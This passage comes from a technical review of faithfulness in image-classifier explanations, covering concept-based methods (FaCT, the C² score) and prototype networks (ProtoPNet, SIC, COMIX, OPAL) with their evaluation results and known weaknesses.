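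*FaCT* therefore includes a deletion test on 400 images from 50 classes. When the researchers removed concepts in order of their contributions, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by two earlier measures of importance. One of those measures needs many trial deletions, and because FaCT has so many concepts, the researchers had to run it at an eighth of its usual setting.

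In the earlier layers, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The cause was a small set of concepts that were active in every image, probably because they represent the average features. These concepts seem to act as a substitute for the missing bias terms, much as the image border did in some B-cos networks. When the researchers protected them from deletion, FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking.

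The mask K also hides competition between concepts. Suppose the autoencoder can keep only two concepts at the bus's position. "Yellow" is kept with an activation of 1, while a third concept is dropped with an activation of 0.9. If a change elsewhere raised the third concept's activation to 1.1, it would displace "yellow". The map for "yellow" is exact, but it does not show this effect.

### The C² score

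A concept is useful to people only if it responds to the same kind of thing in different images. The C² score measures this without human labels, by using DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, to compare image regions:

1. Compute DINOv2's features for every pixel of the images that activate the concept most.
2. For each image, average these features, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the concept. This describes what the concept responded to.
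3. Compute the cosine similarity between the descriptions of every two images, and average the results, with more weight on images that activate the concept strongly.
4. Subtract the score of a random concept, which has a random map on each image.

Subtraction matters because some methods find separate concepts for each class. Two random regions from pictures of buses already resemble each other, so a random concept scores about 0.40 within a class but only 0.0005 across all of ImageNet.

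In a late layer of a B-cos ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, and the network's own channels, used as concepts, scored 0.09. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT, which finds separate concepts for each class in an ordinary network, but the comparison favours FaCT. Average similarity cannot exceed 1, so after the subtraction a method with class-specific concepts can score at most about 0.6, while one with shared concepts can score close to 1. CRAFT's maps are also coarse, so they mix neighbouring regions into the description.

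The score depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar. If its features mainly represent objects, a concept that reliably detects yellow could score badly because it responds to buses, lemons and raincoats. The paper does not establish how well DINOv2 features work for scoring different kinds of concept.

This dependence matters more in a follow-up from the same institute. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) finds concepts in CLIP after smoothing its features so that regions with similar features in DINO, DINOv2's predecessor, get similar values. The concepts reached a C² score of 0.465, but a method that uses DINO's features to define similarity should do well on a score based on DINOv2. The paper's user study, with about 1,000 concepts and five raters for each, is more independent evidence that the concepts are consistent.

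*DUNE* (2026) instead compares images using the features of the network under study. This removes the need for an outside judge, but a concept can then score well because its images have similar features in the network, even if people see nothing in common among them.

### What people saw in the concepts

Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each FaCT concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent the concept was. The study covered 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late layer of a DenseNet-121, and 30 ordinary B-cos channels from each layer. In both layers, participants found the FaCT concepts much more interpretable than the channels.

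The study also tested whether the pixel maps helped. For each FaCT concept, some participants saw the images with maps and others saw them without. Maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and the rating of one concept, for upward curves, rose by 2.5 points. A curve shared by ten photographs is hard to see without the maps.

The published comparison, however, covers concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps. Some of these probably got low ratings by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters even without maps, so part of the gain may not come from the maps.

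For late-layer concepts, all 38 participants' ratings correlated positively with the C² score, and 20 participants had correlations above 0.7. So the score captures something people recognise, at least in late layers. But a concept can look consistent in its ten strongest images and respond to other things in the thousands of weaker ones.

### Names and alternative concepts

FaCT does not name its concepts. The researchers described four of the concepts behind the basketball mistake as "ball", "jersey", "person with shirt" and "limbs". They also had an automatic method choose names from common English words, and the best of its top three suggestions for each concept were, in the same order, "balls", "jerseys", "rugby" and "flexible". The choice of names does not change the concepts' contributions. To check a name, we would have to change the named thing in the picture and see whether the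 concept's activation changes too, as Raman and colleagues did for birds.

The concepts are not unique either. In the bus example, a different autoencoder could use the two features directly as its concepts, with activations of 3 and 1. It would rebuild the same features and give the same logit and pixel map, but its concepts would contribute 1.5 and 1 to the logit. The second concept would still respond only to the paint, but the first would respond to the tyre, the paint and the road, so the name "wheel" would no longer fit it.

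Training narrows the choice of concepts by favouring sets in which a few concepts are enough for each position. To measure how much it does so, the researchers trained autoencoders on the same DenseNet-121 layers with different limits on the number of active concepts. The resulting sets had a similarity score of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one, where 1 means identical sets. Many concepts therefore reappear from one run to the next, but two exact explanations of the same photograph can still list different concepts.

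## Do prototype explanations point to the right part of the image?

With FaCT, people have to guess what each concept stands for. A prototype network instead marks a part of the new picture and shows it next to a part of a training picture that has similar features. A birdwatcher can then see, for example, that the two birds' heads look alike, without anyone having to name the feature. But the comparison explains the decision only if the marked parts are the ones that produced the score.

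### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it mainly on the CUB bird photographs. It classifies a picture in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture (224 by 224 pixels) into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 features.
2. Every class has ten prototypes, which are feature lists of the same length. The network measures the distance d between each prototype and each of the 49 cells, and converts it into a similarity.
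3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of these scores, with no bias term.

The conversion in the second step is

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores only 0.7.

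During training, the prototypes can at first take any values. The training procedure then replaces each one with the features of the nearest cell from a training image of the same class. Each prototype therefore comes from a particular place in a training image, which the explanation can display.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched one prototype with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched another with a score of 4.392. If both weights kept their starting value of 1, these matches would add 10.891 to the logit. ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the ordinary version of the underlying network, depending on which network was used.

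### From a grid cell to a patch of pixels

The prototypes' contributions sum to the logit, so the explanation is exact in terms of similarities. Marking the matching part of the image takes a further step that the classifier does not use. Software enlarges the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the image, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. For the image the prototype came from, it then draws the smallest rectangle around the highest 5% of the values.

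This assumes that a cell's features come from the pixels at the same position. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) point out that in the deep networks ProtoPNet uses, each cell can depend on the whole image. They use a tiny network to prove that the enlarged map can mark the wrong place.

The example picture has 3 by 3 pixels, all zero except for a 1 in the top left corner. The first layer moves everything one step down and to the right, so the 1 lands in the centre. The second layer makes the same move and keeps only every second position, which leaves a 2 by 2 grid with a 1 in the bottom right. Enlarging this grid to the size of the picture highlights the bottom right, although the value came from the top left. The network's linear map would instead give the top left pixel a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

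The heatmap also shows all 49 similarities, although only the highest counts toward the score. The rectangle always covers at least a twentieth of the image, however many pixels the score depended on.

The tiny network proves that the location can be wrong, but not that it often is in trained networks. To measure this, Wolf and colleagues computed Shapley values for the distance between prototype and picture. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the output when that pixel is revealed, averaged over every possible order of revealing the pixels. For the earlier classifier with the logit 6 × box × cat, the cat and the litter box would get 3 each. A photograph has far too many pixel combinations to calculate the values exactly, so Wolf and colleagues approximated them.

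They then deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the training picture that each prototype came from. The distance to the prototype starts at zero for that picture, and it should rise quickly if the ranking is good. The table shows the average rise on their scale.

| Pictures | Ranking from ProtoPNet's map | Ranking from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.0004 | 3.72 |
| Dogs | 0.0018 | 1.85 |
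| Chest X-rays | 0.0014 | 8.82 |

Deleting the pixels that ProtoPNet's own map ranked highest barely changed the distance. The pattern of deletion may explain some of the gap, since scattered blank pixels can disturb a network more than one compact blank patch. But a factor of more than 1,000 is hard to explain that way. ProtoPNet's ranking of bird parts also did badly in the FunnyBirds deletion test.

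The Shapley maps are much harder to read. They suggest that a prototype contains information from most of the picture, including large parts of the background. For the X-rays, ProtoPNet marked mostly background as the source of its prototypes, while the Shapley maps included parts of the lungs but also the heart and spine. A doctor who read the rectangle as "this spot looks like that spot" would misunderstand the model, because the information in a prototype isn't limited to one spot.

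### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image parts that a ProtoPNet matches also look alike to people. For correctly classified pictures of birds, they chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for a change to the picture, too small for people to see, that would move the best match elsewhere. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

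The networks still classified the species correctly. But in one example, the prototype of a bird's head now matched the stomach, with a higher similarity than it had for the head. Hoffmann and colleagues show one such example for each of three networks in the main paper.

The heatmap may still have marked the right place, because the change altered the patches involved and may have made the features in the stomach's cell similar to those of the head. But similar features don't imply similar appearance, so the pair of pictures explains little.

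Such changes can also test whether an explanation marks the right place. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that Sacha and colleagues (2024) used deliberately altered images to evaluate spatial misalignment, a mismatch between the place an explanation marks and the pixels that affect the similarity to the prototype.

### Similar in what respect?

Even when a patch is in the right place, the reason for a match can be unclear. One red wing could match another because of its colour or its shape. Ma, Zhao and colleagues therefore changed prototype networks in *This Looks Like Those* (2023) so that several patches illustrate each prototype. If the patches are all red but differ in shape, colour is the more likely reason. They report accuracy comparable to the original networks.

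More examples would not help with a property that people can't see. In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the pictures of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces of compression. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested them on pictures of those 100 species, with and without compression.

The two versions of a picture looked almost the same to people, but the similarity scores dropped sharply without compression. Accuracy fell too, so the networks had used the compression traces to recognise the species. Their explanations showed only matching parts of birds. The same problem could arise when training pictures come from two hospitals with different equipment. Hoffmann and colleagues found that more varied training pictures and adversarial training made the networks more robust but less accurate.

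Baniecki and Biecek gave bird classifiers prototypes taken from photographs of cars and let the classifiers adapt to them. The classifiers were ProtoViT models, which are prototype networks based on a vision transformer. In a milder version, the prototypes came from 13 bird species that were not among the 200 classes. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on the original bird species.

| Network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
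|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best network for classifying birds lost only 1.5 points of accuracy when its prototypes came from photographs of cars. One explanation matched a bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. A prototype is a reference point among the network's features, and a varied set of prototypes is apparently enough to tell birds apart, whatever photographs are used. We therefore can't conclude from good accuracy that the displayed photographs are meaningful.

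People can easily notice car prototypes in a bird classifier, but they would not easily notice prototypes from the wrong birds. Even the car prototypes can seem sensible, since black wings matched black car doors and orange birds matched orange cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people look for a resemblance in such pairs and usually find one, which they call visual confirmation bias. They cite HIVE, a large human study from 2022 that examined this bias and compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM. *Keep the Faith*, by Wolf and colleagues, cites other studies that found people understand example-based explanations most easily.

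In a third experiment, Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets, another kind of prototype network, to classify medical images but change their answer whenever a small mark appeared in a corner. The training also kept the explanation close to that of the unmarked picture. For pictures of skin lesions, the mark changed 82% to 91% of the predictions, depending on the network. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by 0.1 to 4.8 percentage points. The explanation could therefore point to the lesion even when the mark had changed the answer. This manipulation requires control over the training, so it is mainly a risk when people use a classifier that someone else has trained.

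### Tracing a similarity back to the pixels

Dynamic linear networks could replace the enlarged grid. If a B-cos network computes the features f of an image x, then f = W(x)x, so any weighted sum of the features is also linear in the pixels for that image.

ProtoPNet's distances do not fit this scheme well. The squared distance between the features and a prototype p is

‖f − p‖² = ‖f‖² − 2p·f + ‖p‖²

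and the last term comes from the prototype alone, so no pixel accounts for it. SIC, the classifier that Wolf and colleagues built on a B-cos network, uses a B-cos unit instead. With v as the stored feature list, rescaled to length 1, the similarity is

similarity = |cos(f, v)|^(B−1) × v·f = [|cos(f, v)|^(B−1) × vᵀW(x)]x

The part in square brackets has one weight per pixel value, so multiplying it by the image gives a contribution map for the similarity. (SIC sets negative features to zero before the comparison, which works like a ReLU and becomes part of W(x).)

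Suppose a photograph of a dog on a sofa has the features (3, 4), with (1, 3) coming from the dog and (2, 1) from the sofa. The stored list is (0, 1) and B is 2. The cosine is 0.8, so the similarity is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The dog contributes 2.4 of this and the sofa 0.8.

As with other B-cos maps, these contributions don't predict the effect of deleting part of the image. If removing the sofa left the dog's contributions unchanged, the similarity would fall by only 0.35, because the cosine would rise.

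SIC avoids the grid by comparing whole photographs. It represents each photograph as one list of 128 features and stores three such lists for each class, taken from real training pictures. The logit is the sum of the three similarities, divided by a constant, plus a fixed bias. The user sees the three training pictures, their similarity scores, and maps of the pixels that mattered in each picture. The maps show which pixels made the photograph similar to the class's examples, but not whether one part looks like another.

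The table compares accuracy on dog breed photographs, PASCAL VOC objects and chest X-rays. For each task, ProtoPNet, SIC and the first two classifiers use the same type of network, while BagNet uses its own.

| Classifier | Dogs | Objects | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 96.7% | 79.8% |
| B-cos network | 85.5% | 96.9% | 78.7% |
| SIC | 83.5% | 97.0% | 79.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 74.7% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
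| BagNet | 62.3% | 94.6% | 77.7% |

SIC was clearly less accurate than an ordinary network only on the dog images. Its maps also showed some odd evidence. In one stored example for the class "person", the network relied heavily on two ceiling lights, which it may have confused with eyes. In an example for "monitor", the evidence included the keyboard. In the X-ray classifier, the maps of some stored examples covered most of the picture, and Wolf and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

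### Does the proof of faithfulness hold?

Wolf and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on the six axioms mentioned earlier, but their proofs treat W(x) as fixed. This matters most for the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same outputs for every input to have the same explanations. The proof starts from two such networks, for which

W₁(x)x = W₂(x)x for every x

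and concludes that W₁(x) and W₂(x) are equal. This is correct for matrices that never change, but not for matrices that depend on the image. The earlier B-cos unit with two exact maps is a counterexample. Its B-cos map and its gradient map differ, but both reproduce the output for every input with a positive first pixel, and someone could build a network around either one.

The axiom therefore doesn't follow from exactness. SIC solves the enlarged-grid problem but doesn't settle which of the many exact maps to choose. Its FunnyBirds result is better evidence for it.

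### One feature at a time

*COMIX* also starts from a B-cos network, but compares one feature at a time:

1. Find the training picture with the most similar features overall, and take its class as a provisional answer.
2. Select the features that say most about whether a picture belongs to that class.
3. For each selected feature, find the training pictures in which its value is closest to its value in the new picture.
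4. Let the labels of these training pictures vote on the final answer.

Each feature has its own row of W(x), so the explanation can show which pixels produced the feature's value in the new image and in the matching training images. In this respect, COMIX is closer than SIC to the original idea of matching parts.

However, the match in the third step compares only two numbers. A feature with the value 2.1 in both pictures could come from an ear in one and a carpet in the other. The maps would show this, but the vote would still count. The first step also influences the answer because it determines which features vote, yet the displayed matches don't explain how the provisional class was chosen. *COMIX* proves that its explanations are sufficient to determine the prediction, assuming that every vote agrees with the provisional class. But in one published example, seven of the matching pictures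 showed a Bombay cat and the eighth showed a boxer dog.

On ImageNet, COMIX reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos transformer and 78.9% for an ordinary one. The gap between COMIX and the B-cos transformer was larger for birds, where COMIX reached 74.1% and the B-cos transformer 79.2%.

The evidence for faithfulness is mixed. COMIX scored 0.74 on an insertion test, far above the best competing method's 0.49. But on the matching deletion test, where lower is better, it scored 0.121, the worst of all seven methods, while the best scored 0.110. The competitors' scores come from another publication, so the comparison may also reflect differences between the networks.

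### Prototypes that never change

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the training of prototype networks by fixing the prototypes in advance. Each class gets its own five output channels, called slots, so a classifier for 200 bird species has 1,000 slots. In each grid cell, a softmax across all the slots makes their values sum to 1. The network then takes each slot's highest value across the grid and rescales the resulting vector to length 1.

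To choose a class, OPAL compares this list with a fixed target for each class. The target is 1/√5, or about 0.45, in the class's five slots and zero elsewhere. The list's cosine with the target is 1 when its evidence is spread evenly over all five slots, but only 0.45 when the evidence is all in one of them. This rewards the network for finding several kinds of evidence.

The slots compete through a softmax, which keeps them from all peaking in the same place. Carretero and colleagues measured this overlap with a score that is 0% when the five slots of a class peak in five different cells and 100% when they all peak in one. For birds, the score was 77.3% without the softmax and 1.7% with it.

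OPAL was also more accurate than the ordinary network on all five collections in the main comparison, by 1.56 points on average. For birds, its accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. But on ImageNet, it was 0.6 points less accurate. Prototype explanations therefore don't have to reduce accuracy, at least for telling similar species or models apart.

Two further scores use the parts that people marked in the bird photographs. Consistency measures whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird in different pictures, and stability measures whether it still matches that part after random noise is added. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

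| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

LucidPPN used a separate model that finds object parts, which may explain its high consistency. OPAL came second on both scores without such a model. But a consistency of about 50 means that many slots do not reliably match one part of the bird, so a slot that marked the beak in one picture may not mark it in the next.

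OPAL finds the marked patch for a slot by rescaling the position of a grid cell to the size of the picture, as ProtoPNet does, so the objection from *Keep the Faith* also applies to Carretero and colleagues' description of the patch as the "exact evidence" for the slot. Two slots can peak in different cells and still depend on the same pixels. Tracing each slot back to the pixels would show whether they do. However, OPAL's experiments use ordinary networks with bias terms, whose linear maps would leave part of each slot's value unexplained.
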